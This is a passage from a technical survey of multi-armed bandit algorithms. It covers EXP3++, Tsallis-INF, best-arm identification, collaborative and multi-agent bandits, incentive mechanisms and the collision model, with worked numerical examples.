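The first cap in step 2 keeps the forced share of the pulls at or below one half. With three arms it matters only in the first three rounds. The second cap equals the learning rate, and it protects the worst-case guarantee. The cost of starting with equal weights is at most 2√(Kt ln K), twice as much as in EXP3, because η is half as large. The noise costs at most √(Kt ln K), since p(a) is never less than half of q(a). The forced pulls cost at most 1 each, and K arms at the second cap add up to at most √(Kt ln K) pulls. The total is

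R(t) ≤ 4√(Kt ln K),

which is the bound that Seldin and Slivkins proved. It holds whatever the agent puts in place of the third expression, so an agent with badly wrong gap estimates keeps this guarantee.

At round 10,000 with three arms, the second cap is 0.0030. If the weighted totals equal their expected values, L(B) is 1,000 above L(A) and L(C) is 3,000 above it. The exponential weights are then 95.4% for A, 4.6% for B and 0.01% for C. After mixing in the forced exploration, the agent pulls B with probability 4.9% and C with probability 0.31%, so nearly all pulls of C are now forced. A single pull of C that gives no reward adds 319 to C's weighted total, so the record of a rarely tried arm is noisy.

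An estimate that is too low causes extra pulls, which correct it. When D(a) is accurate, the rate β ln t / (tΔ(a)²) yields about β(ln t)² / (2Δ(a)²) pulls over t rounds. The confidence radius is then about Δ(a) × √(α / (β ln t)), which shrinks relative to the gap as t grows. Using the estimate therefore reduces exploration, but the agent still collects enough samples to keep the estimate reliable.

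### Adding up the rates

In the stochastic case, the agent pulls a worse arm either because of forced exploration or because of the exponential weights.

Once D(a) is at least half the gap, the forced rate in round s is at most 4β ln s / (sΔ(a)²). The sum of ln s / s up to round t is about ½(ln t)², so there are at most about 2β(ln t)² / Δ(a)² forced pulls. Multiplying by the gap gives a regret of at most about 2β(ln t)² / Δ(a).

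The exponential weights add little to the number of pulls of arm a as long as L(a) stays well above the best arm's total. The expected difference after t rounds is tΔ(a), and the proof requires the actual difference to be at least half of that. Since the agent pulls both arms with probability at least β ln t / (tΔ(a)²), a single weighted loss is at most tΔ(a)² / (β ln t), and the variances add up to at most 2t²Δ(a)² / (β ln t). By a version of Bernstein's inequality for sums whose terms depend on the past, the difference is more than about 2tΔ(a)/√β below its expected value with probability at most 1/t. For β = 256, this shortfall is tΔ(a)/8. When the difference is at least half its expected value, the weight of arm a in round s is at most exp(−¼Δ(a)√(s ln K / K)), and these weights sum to at most 32K / (Δ(a)² ln K) over all rounds.

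Adding both parts over the worse arms gives regret of order Σ (ln t)² / Δ(a). The extra logarithm compared with UCB probably comes more from the exponential weights than from the gap estimate, since Seldin and Slivkins had already obtained a bound of the same order for an agent that knows the gaps exactly. Without the ln t in the exploration rate, the noise in the weighted totals would outgrow tΔ(a) at the required failure probability.

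Seldin and Lugosi add a term of order K/Δ(a)³ for the rounds before the estimates are reliable, assuming that the agent always pulls the wrong arm in those rounds. The adversarial bound also covers stochastic rewards and gives a smaller figure. If the agent pulled B in all six trillion rounds before B's guarantee starts, its regret would be 600 billion, but the adversarial bound limits regret over those rounds to about 18 million.

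These constants are too large for the logarithmic guarantee to matter in practice. For the three arms, 2β(ln t)² × (1/0.1 + 1/0.3) becomes smaller than 4√(Kt ln K) only after about 460 billion rounds. Until then, the worst-case bound is tighter, even for stochastic rewards.

Because β is so large, the caps set the exploration rates throughout any ordinary run, so EXP3++ reduces to EXP3 with a fixed schedule of forced exploration. The *Policies.Exp3PlusPlus* module in SMPyBandits uses α = 3 and β = 256 by default, and therefore behaves this way unless the user changes them.

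Actual regret should be much lower than the bounds. If the weighted totals always equalled their expected values, EXP3++ would have a regret of about 200 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 134 from the pull-count equation for UCB. Over a million rounds, EXP3++ would have a regret of about 460, more than half of it from forced exploration, compared with about 338 for UCB. Noise in the totals probably raises the regret of EXP3++ further.

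### From switching modes to a single rule

SAO, introduced by Bubeck and Slivkins in *The best of both worlds* (2012), was the first algorithm with good guarantees for both stochastic and adversarial rewards. It starts with a strategy for stochastic rewards and tests whether the data fit that assumption. If a test fails, the agent switches to a strategy for adversarial rewards for the rest of the run. Bubeck's blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives SAO's regret as order (ln T)² for stochastic rewards and √(KT (ln T)³) for adversarial ones.

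Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang improved this approach in 2016. Their algorithm has regret of order ln T / Δ in the stochastic case and √(KT ln T) in the adversarial case. Because the switch is permanent, the agent has to know the length of the run. If it doesn't, it must restart in phases of doubling length, which raises the stochastic regret to order (ln t)² / Δ.

Seldin and Slivkins avoided the switch by running both mechanisms in every round. Their agent estimated gaps from the weighted totals, and its regret was of order (ln t)³ / Δ plus a constant of order Δ × e^(1/Δ²). For a gap of 0.1, that constant is about 10⁴². They supported their results for the stochastic case with experiments. Seldin and Lugosi removed the exponential constant and one factor of ln t by estimating gaps from plain averages instead.

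EXP3++ has a bound only on its expected regret against an adversary. Auer and Chiang's algorithm also limits the probability of a large regret. They proved that algorithms with such stronger guarantees in the adversarial case must have higher regret in the stochastic case. Seldin and Lugosi left open whether an agent with only a √t bound on expected regret against an adversary could also achieve ln t regret in the stochastic case.

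Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, answered that question with Tsallis-INF, which doesn't estimate gaps. Here are the orders of growth, where the terms with Δ are sums over the worse arms:

| Algorithm | Stochastic regret | Adversarial regret | Needs the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Slivkins | (ln T)² | √(KT (ln T)³) | Yes |
| Seldin and Slivkins | (ln t)³/Δ | √(Kt ln K) | No |
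| Auer and Chiang | ln T/Δ | √(KT ln T) | Yes |
| Seldin and Lugosi | (ln t)²/Δ | √(Kt ln K) | No |
| Zimmert and Seldin | ln t/Δ | √(Kt) | No |

### How Tsallis-INF avoids the gap estimate

Tsallis-INF uses the same weighted totals as EXP3 but turns them into probabilities differently. In each round the agent picks the probabilities that minimize

Σ p(a)L(a) − (4/η) Σ √p(a).

The first sum favours arms with low losses, and the second favours spreading the pulls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

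p(a) = 4 / (η² (L(a) − x)²),

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In EXP3 the probability of a worse arm falls exponentially with its loss total, but here it falls only as the inverse square. Suppose that η = 2/√t and that L(a) is tΔ(a) above the best arm's total. The best arm has a probability close to 1, so its total is about √t above x, and

p(a) ≈ 1 / (1 + Δ(a)√t)².

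At round 10,000 this probability is 0.8% for B and 0.1% for C, compared with 4.9% and 0.31% under EXP3++. Later in the run it is close to 1/(tΔ(a)²), which is the gap-based exploration rate without the factor β ln t. Summed over rounds, the probabilities give about ln t / Δ(a)² pulls.

This is only a sketch, because the weighted total of an arm with so few pulls can be off by an amount comparable to tΔ(a). The proof doesn't require the totals to be accurate. It starts from a bound that holds for any rewards, up to a small extra term:

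R(t) ≤ C × Σ √(p_s(a)/s), summed over rounds s and over all arms except the best,

where C is a constant and p_s(a) is the probability in round s. With K arms, the square roots in one round add up to at most √K, and the sum of 1/√s is at most 2√t. That gives 2C√(Kt) in the adversarial case.

In the stochastic case, regret is also the sum of Δ(a) × p_s(a). Taking twice the bound and subtracting this sum gives

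R(t) ≤ Σ (2C√(p_s(a)/s) − Δ(a) p_s(a)).

Each term is at most C²/(sΔ(a)), whatever the probability, so the regret is at most about C² ln t / Δ(a) for each worse arm. Large probabilities would raise both the bound and the regret that the proof subtracts. This version of the argument needs a single best arm, because a second arm with zero gap would leave a term with nothing to subtract from it.

Bubeck's post explains that other powers between 0 and 1 in place of the square root also give √(KT) regret in the adversarial case, though ½ has the best constant. Zimmert and Seldin show that ½ achieves the best order in both the adversarial and stochastic cases.

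The pessimistic estimate D(a) remains valid if the agent chooses arms with Tsallis-INF, as long as the rewards are stochastic, but it may stay at zero. With α = 3, D(a) becomes positive only after about 1.5 ln t / Δ(a)² pulls of arm a, even if the averages are exactly right and the best arm's radius is negligible. The sketch above gives arm a only ln t / Δ(a)² pulls.

EXP3++ pulls each suboptimal arm a on the order of (ln t)² / Δ(a)² times, so its estimate eventually approaches the true gap. Estimating the gap explicitly is therefore worth the extra regret mainly when somebody needs the gap itself. For low regret alone, Tsallis-INF is simpler and has the better guarantee.

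### Between stochastic and adversarial rewards

Many real reward sequences are neither stochastic nor adversarial. Seldin and Slivkins studied two intermediate cases. In the moderately contaminated stochastic regime, an adversary corrupts some observations, but on average the corruption reduces the gap by no more than half. In the adversarial regime with a gap, rewards follow no distribution, but one arm's total loss stays below the others' by a steady margin. Their 2014 algorithm keeps its logarithmic guarantee in both cases.

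The 2017 version loses these guarantees and keeps only the worst-case bound, because a plain average covers only the rounds in which the agent pulled the arm. Suppose B pays 1 with probability 0.2 in the first 1,000 rounds and 0.9 in the next 9,000, while another arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 throughout. If the agent pulls B in half of the early rounds and 1% of the later ones, B's plain average is about 0.31, and the agent would conclude that B is worse by 0.29. Over all 10,000 rounds, B's average is 0.83, so B is better by 0.23. The weighted total gives the right figure on average, with a typical error of about 0.03 per round.

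Seldin and Lugosi think that covering these cases may require better gap estimates from weighted losses. Zimmert and Seldin prove improved bounds for Tsallis-INF, which uses weighted losses throughout, in the contaminated regime and against the stochastically constrained adversary. In the latter setting, the arms' means may drift but the gaps between them stay fixed, as when a shop's sales rise and fall with the season by the same amount for every version of its website.

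### Dropping arms and committing early

An agent can also use a gap estimate to decide when to stop pulling an arm for good. In arm elimination, it pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its pessimistic gap estimate is positive.

With the radius √(2 ln T / N) and averages equal to the true means, the agent drops C after 819 pulls of each arm. It can't separate A and B within 10,000 rounds, so they share the remaining pulls equally, and B gets about 4,590 in total. The regret is about 705, compared with 134 for UCB, and over a million rounds it is about 1,474, compared with 338. However, elimination gives the agent equal amounts of data on the surviving arms and confidence bounds that show each dropped arm is worse. A designer may also prefer elimination when the agent should switch arms rarely, since it can pull each arm in long blocks. Dropping an arm is safe only if its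 rewards don't change later.

Explore-then-commit is simpler still. The agent pulls each arm m times and then plays the one with the highest average until the end. With m = 160, the chance that B's average beats A's is about 3%. Exploration adds 64 to the regret, and the risk of committing to B adds about 28 over 10,000 rounds, for a total of 92, compared with 134 for UCB. But the probability of a wrong choice doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, so over a million rounds the same m gives a regret of about 3,000. A good m depends on the horizon and on the gap, which the agent doesn't know. The rule suits a short run in which the designer has a fair idea of the gaps.

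### Sampling to find the best arm

If only the final choice matters, as when a company tests several designs on a panel and launches only one, regret during the test is irrelevant. This problem is called best arm identification.

UCB-E, by Audibert and colleagues, pulls the arm with the highest average plus √(a/N), where a is an exploration parameter. With a = 2 ln t it is UCB1, and larger values make it explore more. GapE, which Gabillon and colleagues introduced in 2011, is for several bandits that share one budget of pulls. It chooses the arm with the highest value of

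−(estimated gap) + b√(a/N),

where rewards lie between 0 and b, and the gap is the plain difference of averages. For the leading arm, the gap is its lead over the runner-up. UCB-E's index would favour bandits whose arms all pay well, whereas GapE favours close contests. Within a single bandit, the two rules differ only in how they treat the leader, which GapE pulls about as often as the runner-up.

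H, the sum of b²/Δ² over all arms, measures the difficulty of the problem. For A, B and C, H is 100 + 100 + 11 = 211. If a is close to n/H, where n is the budget, and the averages equal the true means, GapE gives A and B about 47% of the pulls each and C about 5%. Over 10,000 rounds this would add about 630 to the regret, nearly five times as much as UCB would.

*Semi-overlapping multi-bandit best arm identification for sequential support network learning* (Antos, Millinghoffer and Antal, 2025) improves the guarantees for GapE. It considers two bandits with two arms each, a budget of 20,000 pulls and H = 25 (the value if every gap is 0.4). The original bound on the probability of a wrong choice is 619 in this case, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The new bound is 0.13 if the agent starts with one pull per arm, and 0.0003 if it starts with 152.

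The right value of a depends on H, and so on the gaps that the agent is trying to learn. Gabillon and colleagues therefore gave adaptive versions that don't need H. In their simulations on synthetic problems, GapE and its adaptive versions did better than uniform sampling and better than running UCB-E in each bandit with an equal share of the budget. The best a in those simulations was between 2n/H and 8n/H, but the bound of Antos and colleagues allows at most about 0.66n/H when the agent starts with one pull per arm. The proof for EXP3++ also needs a value of β that is far from the one that works best.

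GapE spends many pulls on near-ties, even when either arm would do. In *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing*, Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues (2026) found this to be a problem when choosing the best program for each of many games. Several programs tied for best in 370 of the 1,085 games in their Ludii collection. Their alternative gives the next pull to the arm whose confidence bound implies the largest possible change in regret. For the current leader, this is the distance from its average down to its lower bound. For any other arm, it is the distance from the leader's average up to that arm's upper bound. They report substantially lower average regret and fewer wrong choices than earlier methods.

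Successive Rejects drops the worst arm at the end of each phase, and Sequential Halving drops the worse half of the arms. Neither waits for confidence intervals to separate, but the original versions of both must be given the total number of pulls in advance.

### A test of EXP3++ beside other algorithms

*NCCL-BOT* (Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 families of bandit algorithms on a practical problem at NVIDIA. When many graphics processors exchange data, a software library called NCCL must choose a communication method for each operation. The arms are these methods, and faster exchanges earn higher rewards. Removing the methods that NCCL's own model predicts to be slow leaves two to five arms, usually two.

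They measured 100 exchanges with each method and replayed the times to the algorithms. They tuned each family in 151 trials on 146 situations with 4 or 8 computers, then tested the best settings on 154 other situations, mostly with 16 or 32 computers, for 100 rounds each. The table gives the extra time relative to always using the best method.

| Rule | Average extra time | Situations with more than 10% extra |
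|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 1.6% | 1 |
| Explore-then-commit | 4.7% | 11 |
| NCCL's own model | 6.1% | 19 |
| Tsallis-INF | 9.8% | 37 |
| EXP3 | 10.6% | 55 |
| EXP3++ | 29.6% | 122 |
| Random choice | 46.9% | 125 |

EXP3++ was the weakest learner, but it was still improving when the runs ended. On a related measure that uses each method's typical time, its loss fell from 44% over the first 10 rounds to 28% over all 100.

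UCB1 had an advantage because it started from the predictions of NCCL's model, while EXP3++ had no such starting point. Without those predictions, and with separate tuning, UCB1 lost 4.8%, still far less than EXP3++. Shteingart and colleagues also attribute EXP3++'s larger loss to loose constants, forced exploration and a mismatch in the scale of the losses.

The learning rate may matter more than any of these. The search varied α, β and the clipping of rewards in EXP3++, but not its learning rate, and none of the trials beat the starting settings. With two arms, the published learning rate is 0.029 at round 100. If one arm's reward is 0.3 lower, which corresponds to a method about 45% slower than the best, the agent still pulls it about 30% of the time at that point. For EXP3, the search raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 1.51 and lowered the exploration rate, which together cut its loss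 on the tuning situations from 14.8% to 5.5%. The result is therefore good evidence against using EXP3++ with its published learning rate in short runs, but weak evidence about gap estimation.

Another test swapped the best and worst methods after 50 rounds. EXP3++ and Tsallis-INF, which have adversarial guarantees, lost 45% and 33%, compared with 6.6% for UCB1 and 51% for explore-then-commit. The guarantees don't help here because they compare the agent with the best single arm over the whole run, while this test compares it with the best arm in each round. UCB1 did well partly because the tested version gives recent rewards more weight than a plain average does.

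## Agents that pool their observations

Hospitals testing the same treatments, or copies of one program choosing among the same servers, can learn faster by sharing data. In this section, several agents can pull the same arm in the same round without affecting each other's rewards.

### Sharing every reward

Suppose m agents face the same arms and see each other's rewards after every round. Each agent can then compute its averages from all the data, and the N in the confidence radius becomes the pooled count, which is the number of pulls by the whole group. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, analyse a version of UCB in which all agents pull the arm with the highest pooled upper bound. By the same argument as for a single agent, the group makes about 8 ln T / Δ² pulls of a worse arm, so each agent makes about

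8 ln T / (mΔ²).

Because m agents pull at once, the group can overshoot by up to m pulls, or one per agent.

With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the group's bound is 7,368 pulls. Split evenly among ten agents, that is about 737 pulls each, so the bound on each agent's regret from that arm falls from 737 to 74.

The real saving is somewhat smaller. For arms A, B and C, the pull-count equation gives about 1,425 pulls of B and 187 of C when the agents make 100,000 pulls in total. The regret is about 20 per agent, compared with 134 for an agent working alone, so pooling among ten agents cuts each agent's regret by a factor of about seven. The pooled data also narrow A's interval, which lowers A's upper bound. B's upper bound can then exceed A's sooner, so the agents try B more often.

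Pooling speeds up gap estimates in the same way. An agent that divided its pulls equally needed about 35,000 rounds before its pessimistic estimate of C's gap was sure to reach half the true gap. Ten such agents that pool their observations need about 3,500 rounds.

### Sharing only now and then

Agents that communicate more can end up with more regret. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2015), in *Regret vs. Communication*, simulated two agents running UCB for 65,536 rounds on two arms with means 0.9 and 0.8. Agents that shared their data after every round up to 4,096 and then stopped ended with much more regret than agents that shared only once, at round 4,096.

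Agents that share constantly explore only as much as they need at the time. By round 4,096, the second pair had about 300 rewards from the worse arm and needed about 200 more by round 65,536. They could no longer share, so each agent collected all 200 itself, for a total of 400. The first pair had explored separately, and when they shared they had about 500 rewards from the worse arm between them. This was more than they needed at round 4,096 but about enough for round 65,536, so they rarely pulled the worse arm again.

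Liu and colleagues use this to derive a rule for a known horizon T, in which m agents share their observations once, at round T^(1/m). By then, an agent using KL-UCB has pulled a worse arm about ln(T^(1/m)) / KL = ln T / (m × KL) times. Pooling the observations of all m agents gives about ln T / KL pulls of that arm, which is what one agent would need for the whole run. The group's total regret therefore doesn't grow with m, to leading order.

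The rule is practical only for very long runs. With ten agents and 10,000 rounds, the agents share at round 3, when they know almost nothing. For them to share at round 1,000, the run would have to last 10^30 rounds. If the agents don't know the horizon T, they have to keep sharing, and the number of exchanges must grow faster than ln ln T to achieve the lowest regret.

### Passing averages along a network

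When agents can communicate only with their neighbours, they can use a gossip or consensus algorithm, in which each agent repeatedly combines its estimates with those it receives. Information then spreads through the network without a central server. Until it has spread, an agent's average differs from the average of all the agents' observations, and its confidence interval has to allow for that error.

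Makridis and Charalambous (2026), in *Cooperative Bandit Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints*, study networks in which a link may work in only one direction and each agent can pull only some of the arms. For every arm, an agent keeps an estimated total reward and an estimated pull count. Each round, it splits both equally among itself and the agents it can send to, then adds up the shares it receives and its own newest pull. Splitting loses nothing, so the estimates across the network always add up to the true totals. An agent divides its estimated total reward by its estimated pull count to get its average for the arm.

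That average differs from the network's average by at most

2c / (n − c),

where n is a weighted average of the agents' pull counts for the arm and c depends only on the network. For c = 5, the error is at most 0.105 when n is 100 and 0.010 when n is 1,000. The sampling error shrinks only like 1/√n, so the network error eventually becomes negligible beside it.

The regret theorem doesn't prove that cooperation helps. It allows each agent about 16α ln(Tg) / Δ² pulls of a worse arm, where g is the number of agents that can pull it, and this bound isn't divided by the size of the network. An earlier step in the proof concerns the pulls of the whole network, so a better bound may be possible. The last term of the theorem should also be 2T^(2−α) instead of 2T^(1−α), so α has to be at least 2. The evidence that cooperation helps comes from simulations of six devices choosing among seven servers,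 in which the cooperating agents had much lower total regret than agents running UCB1 separately.

In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026), each reward has several parts, such as speed and cost, and links between agents work at random. The agents look for the arms that are best on average across the group, although an arm's rewards may differ between agents. The confidence radius is a sampling term plus a constant for the network error, 2√m / (1 − √ρ), where m is the number of agents and ρ is smaller when information spreads faster. For eight agents, this constant is at least 5.7, although rewards lie between 0 and 1.

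Adding the same constant to every arm doesn't change which arm looks best, so the algorithm still works as a selection rule. But the proof of logarithmic regret needs twice the radius to fall below the gap, which the constant prevents. Wang and Xu leave the constant out at this step, so their logarithmic bound is unproven as written. In their simulations, agents using the rule did better than agents that didn't communicate and agents using an elimination rule.

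### Agents that arrive and leave

If agents have different rewards, the best arm for the group can change when agents join or leave, even if no agent's own rewards change. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) lets each newcomer bring an estimate for every arm, with a known limit on its error. The group uses that estimate until the newcomer's own data give a confidence radius smaller than the limit. With three arms, an error limit of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the tenth agent to arrive needs about 260 pulls of an arm to reach that point.

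The group's uncertainty about an arm is the sum of its members' uncertainties, and each arriving agent adds to the regret in proportion to its error on entry. If 100 agents arrive with an error of 0.2 each, the upper bound on the regret from arrivals alone is 40. On the hardest problems, where agents may stay for only one round, no algorithm that coordinates the group's choices can guarantee regret below 10. Newcomers' rewards help determine which arm is best for the group before anyone has data from them.

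Suppose one arm stays best by a fixed margin. Once the group's uncertainty per agent falls below a quarter of that margin and stays there, every agent pulls the best arm. Xu gives conditions under which this happens after about ln T rounds, including a growing population, a limit on arrivals per round, and entry errors that shrink over time.

### Agents with different goals

How much one agent can learn from another depends on how similar they are. *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* (Lin, 2025) studies m agents whose rewards depend on d unknown weights, with σ measuring how much the weights vary between agents. Up to logarithms and constants, pooling gives its full benefit in runs shorter than d/(mσ²) rounds and none in runs longer than d/σ². For ten agents, five weights and σ = 0.1, these limits are 50 and 500 rounds. In a long run, an agent has enough data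 of its own, and the others' data comes from slightly different problems.

In the mixed-reward model, which Réda, Vakili and Kaufmann introduced in 2022, the agents need each other's data however long the run is. Agent i wants the arm with the highest weighted average of everyone's mean rewards,

μ'(a, i) = Σ w(j, i) × μ(a, j), summed over agents j.

Each agent's weights are known and add up to 1. Each agent observes only its own local rewards. The model covers medical teams that treat different groups of patients but also care how well a treatment works for the other teams' patients. If each agent puts all its weight on its own rewards, the agents have separate bandit problems. If all weights are 1/m, they all want the arm that is best on average across the group.

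Suppose two hospitals choose between treatments X and Y, and each gives weight 0.75 to its own patients and 0.25 to the other's.

| Hospital | Own mean, X | Own mean, Y | Mixed mean, X | Mixed mean, Y | Gap of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Y is best for both, but X looks better in Hospital 1's own data. Without communication, Hospital 1 would settle on X and lose 0.1 per round, or about 100,000 over a million rounds.

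### The radius of a weighted average

An average of N rewards has a variance proportional to 1/N, and giving it the weight w multiplies the variance by w². The radius for agent i and arm a is therefore

√(β × Σ w(j, i)² / N(a, j)), summed over agents j,

where N(a, j) is the number of times agent j has pulled the arm. For rewards with σ = 1, β is about 2 ln(1/δ) plus terms that make the intervals hold for all agents, arms and rounds at once. If all weights are 1/m and all counts equal N, the sum is 1/(mN), so the radius again depends on the pooled count. But if one agent has hardly tried the arm, its term dominates the sum, and further pulls by the others barely help.

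The cheapest way to get small enough radii is an optimisation problem. Let agent i pull arm a q(a, i) × ln T times, and let the gap of an agent's best arm be its lead over the runner-up. The problem is to minimize

Σ q(a, i) × Δ(a, i), summed over all arms and agents,

subject to Σ w(j, i)² / q(a, j) ≤ Δ(a, i)² / 2 for every arm a and agent i.

With β = 2 ln T, the condition requires every radius to be no larger than the corresponding gap. Réda and colleagues proved a lower bound of the Lai–Robbins type. For large T, the agents' total regret is at least about c* × ln T, even if they communicate after every round. Here c* is the minimum of a slightly looser version of this problem, which leaves out pulls of an agent's own best arm because they add no regret. The minimum of the version above is at most four times c*.

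For the two hospitals and treatment X, the solution is q = 196 for Hospital 1 and q = 29 for Hospital 2, which gives c* = 34.3. Over a million rounds, that is about 2,710 patients on X at Hospital 1, 400 at Hospital 2 and a total regret of 473. If both hospitals gave X to the same number of patients, the regret would be 1,036. Hospital 1 does most of the testing because each use of X adds less regret there and because it gives its own data more weight.

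### CExp²

The hospitals can't solve this problem in advance because they don't know the gaps. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Collaborative Learning in Bandits* (Shidani and Vakili, 2023) presents CExp² (collaborative double exploration), an algorithm that estimates the gaps roughly, solves the problem with those estimates and then checks the result. The algorithm requires the agents to know T.

1. **First exploration.** Each agent pulls every arm √(ln T) times, rounded up. The agents then share their averages through a server, which is the first round of communication.
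2. **Gap estimates.** The agents compute the mixed averages and their plain differences. They raise any estimate below 1/ln ln T to that value and lower any estimate above ln ln T to that value.
3. **Guided exploration.** They solve the optimisation problem with these estimates. Each agent pulls each arm until its count reaches 18 × q(a, i) × B(T), where B(T) is an upper limit on β for δ = 1/T and is close to 2 ln T in very long runs. Then they share their averages again.
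4. **Final check.** If every radius is less than half the newly estimated gap, each agent plays the arm with the highest mixed average until the end.
5. **Fallback.** If the check fails, the agents discard their data and switch to another algorithm with logarithmic regret.

The proposed fallback is phased elimination. In each phase the agents solve an optimisation problem with their current gap estimates, pull arms accordingly, share data and drop the arms that are clearly worse. Réda and colleagues designed it to find every agent's best arm with few pulls. It is less suitable for keeping regret low, because minimising the number of pulls may still mean many pulls with high regret. When the goal is low regret, the unknown gaps determine both how accurate the estimates must be and how much regret each pull adds, so the guarantee for phased elimination is worse by a factor of order 1/Δ, with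 a further logarithm, where Δ is the smallest gap. PF-UCB, an earlier algorithm by Shi, Shen and Yang for a special choice of weights, also has logarithmic regret with too large a constant.

### Why two rounds usually suffice

The first exploration only needs to estimate the gaps to within a constant factor. With δ = 1/ln T, its confidence radii shrink roughly like √(ln ln T) / (ln T)^(1/4). When T is large enough, they are all less than a quarter of every gap, so with probability at least 1 − 1/ln T, every estimated gap is between half and one and a half times the true gap.

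Errors of that size do little harm. If the estimates are half the true gaps, four times as many pulls are enough to meet the conditions. Using estimated gaps in the sum to be minimized can raise the regret by another factor of three, so the regret from these pulls is at most 12 times the minimum. The guided exploration then shrinks every radius to at most a sixth of the estimated gap, and therefore to at most a quarter of the true gap. The check passes, and the agents choose a wrong arm with probability at most 1/T.

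The first estimates are bad with probability at most 1/ln T. When they are, clipping keeps the regret of the wrong allocation to at most about (ln ln T)⁴ times that of the right one, apart from factors that depend on the gaps. Multiplying this regret by the probability of bad estimates gives a term that grows more slowly than ln T. The check also fails with probability at most 1/ln T, so the fallback adds only a constant to the expected regret. Shidani and Vakili state one implication in this step backwards, but the limit is right. The total expected regret is a constant times c* × ln T, which matches the lower bound in its dependence on the gaps and weights.

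The expected number of communication rounds is at most 2 + ⌈log₂(8/Δ)⌉ / ln T. Phased elimination needs up to ⌈log₂(8/Δ)⌉ rounds, which is seven when the gap Δ is 0.1.

### A million rounds with two hospitals

The guarantee holds only once T is large enough for the lower limit on the estimates, 1/ln ln T, to fall to half the smallest gap. For Hospital 1's gap of 0.1, ln ln T must reach 20, so T must have more than 200 million digits.

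With a million rounds, each hospital first gives each treatment to four patients. The standard error of a mixed gap is then 0.56, larger than either gap. Even if the estimates are exactly right, the lower limit is 0.38, so the algorithm raises Hospital 1's gap from 0.1 to 0.38. B(T) is 64, and the solution requires about 11,000 patients per treatment at Hospital 1 and 5,500 at Hospital 2. The patients on X add about 3,850 to the regret, eight times the lower bound.

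Hospital 1's radius is then 0.062, and half its estimated gap is about 0.05, so the check fails. The hospitals discard the data and start phased elimination from scratch.

Without the lower limit, the hospitals would put 227,000 and 34,000 patients on each treatment. They would pass the check, but their regret would be about 39,700, or 84 times the lower bound. The constant in the proof is even larger, roughly 1,700 times c*. For the two hospitals, this gives a bound above the 600,000 they would lose by giving X to everyone for the whole run. CExp² settles how regret grows in this model, but a designer with a run of ordinary length would want smaller constants and a less drastic fallback.

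### Leaving the exploration to others

In the solution with the lowest total regret, Hospital 2 gives X to about 400 patients, although about 60 would be enough to answer its own question, given Hospital 1's data. It gives X to the other 340 or so for Hospital 1's benefit, and each of them adds 0.5 to Hospital 2's regret. If Hospital 2 cared only about its own objective, it would prefer to stop at about 60.

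The same problem arises when all agents have the same arms and goals. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) tests it with language models in a small game. A safe arm pays 10. An unknown arm costs 8 to pull and pays 24, for a net reward of 16, but the agents don't know this in advance. Once one agent has pulled it, every agent that sees the result knows its value, so each agent would like another to take the risk first.

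Barnea and colleagues cite two earlier results on agents that pool their observations. Bolton and Harris showed in 1999 that agents that share everything explore too little. Jung, Kannan and Lutz showed in 2020 that a free-rider's regret can stay bounded no matter how long the run lasts, because others keep collecting the data it needs.

Many earlier remedies assume that each agent acts only once, so a coordinator who has seen more data can steer it. Barnea and colleagues consider agents that stay for the whole run, with no payments or binding contracts. Their mechanism, CAOS, uses access to the shared data as the only incentive. All agents have the same arms and the same prior beliefs about them. Each round works as follows:

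1. Each agent calculates its expected future reward if the group continues, and compares it with the best it could do alone. If staying is no better, it leaves for good and shares nothing more.
2. The remaining agents pull the arms that the group's algorithm prescribes, and report which arms they pulled.
3. Agents that followed the prescription exchange rewards. The others get nothing and are out of the group.
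4. Each agent forwards the rewards it received to the rest of the group.

The order of the reports matters because, if rewards came first, an agent could pull the arm it thinks best, collect everyone else's data and then leave. The forwarding ensures that all members have the same data and agree on who is still in the group. No agent can then gain by deviating alone, so following CAOS is a Nash equilibrium.

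If the group's algorithm assigns every agent the same arm, each agent's expected regret is no higher than if everyone always cooperated. The agents all face the same decision, so they stay or leave together, and they leave only when they expect to do at least as well alone. With pooled UCB, the regret averaged over the prior is of order Σ ln T / (mΔ) + K.

The guarantee is weaker when agents have different roles. Suppose each agent would have a regret of R on its own, and the group's algorithm picks one agent at random to do most of the exploring, which gives that agent a regret of 2R. The agent leaves as soon as it learns its role, each replacement does the same, and the group dissolves in the first round. CAOS therefore bounds each agent's regret only by that of an imaginary agent that always has the worst role. For an elimination algorithm that spreads the arms over the agents, this still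 gives a bound of order K ln T / (mΔ), where Δ is the smallest gap.

CAOS makes the strong assumption that agents can withhold their pulls and rewards but can't fake them, for example because the environment signs each result. It also requires each agent to average over all the ways the run could continue, which probably takes too much computation in a long run unless the agent approximates. And CAOS is only one of several equilibria. In another, nobody shares anything, and no agent gains by starting to share. In a third, one agent explores and broadcasts its results while the rest only listen. The theorem shows that no agent gains by leaving a CAOS group, but the agents still have to agree to start one.

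## Agents that compete for the same arms

Agents that compete for the same arms have to learn which arms are good and also avoid choosing the same arm at the same time. Most of the theory comes from work on cognitive radio, in which devices look for free frequencies and choose among them on their own.

### The collision model

There are M agents and K arms, with M ≤ K (M no longer stands for the best mean). In each round, every agent pulls one arm. An agent alone on its arm receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution. If two or more agents pull the same arm, they collide and each receives 0. In the basic version, an arm has the same mean for every agent. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, distinguish several versions by what the agents observe. With collision sensing, an agent learns whether it collided. Otherwise it sees only its reward, and a 0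 can come from a collision or from the arm's distribution.

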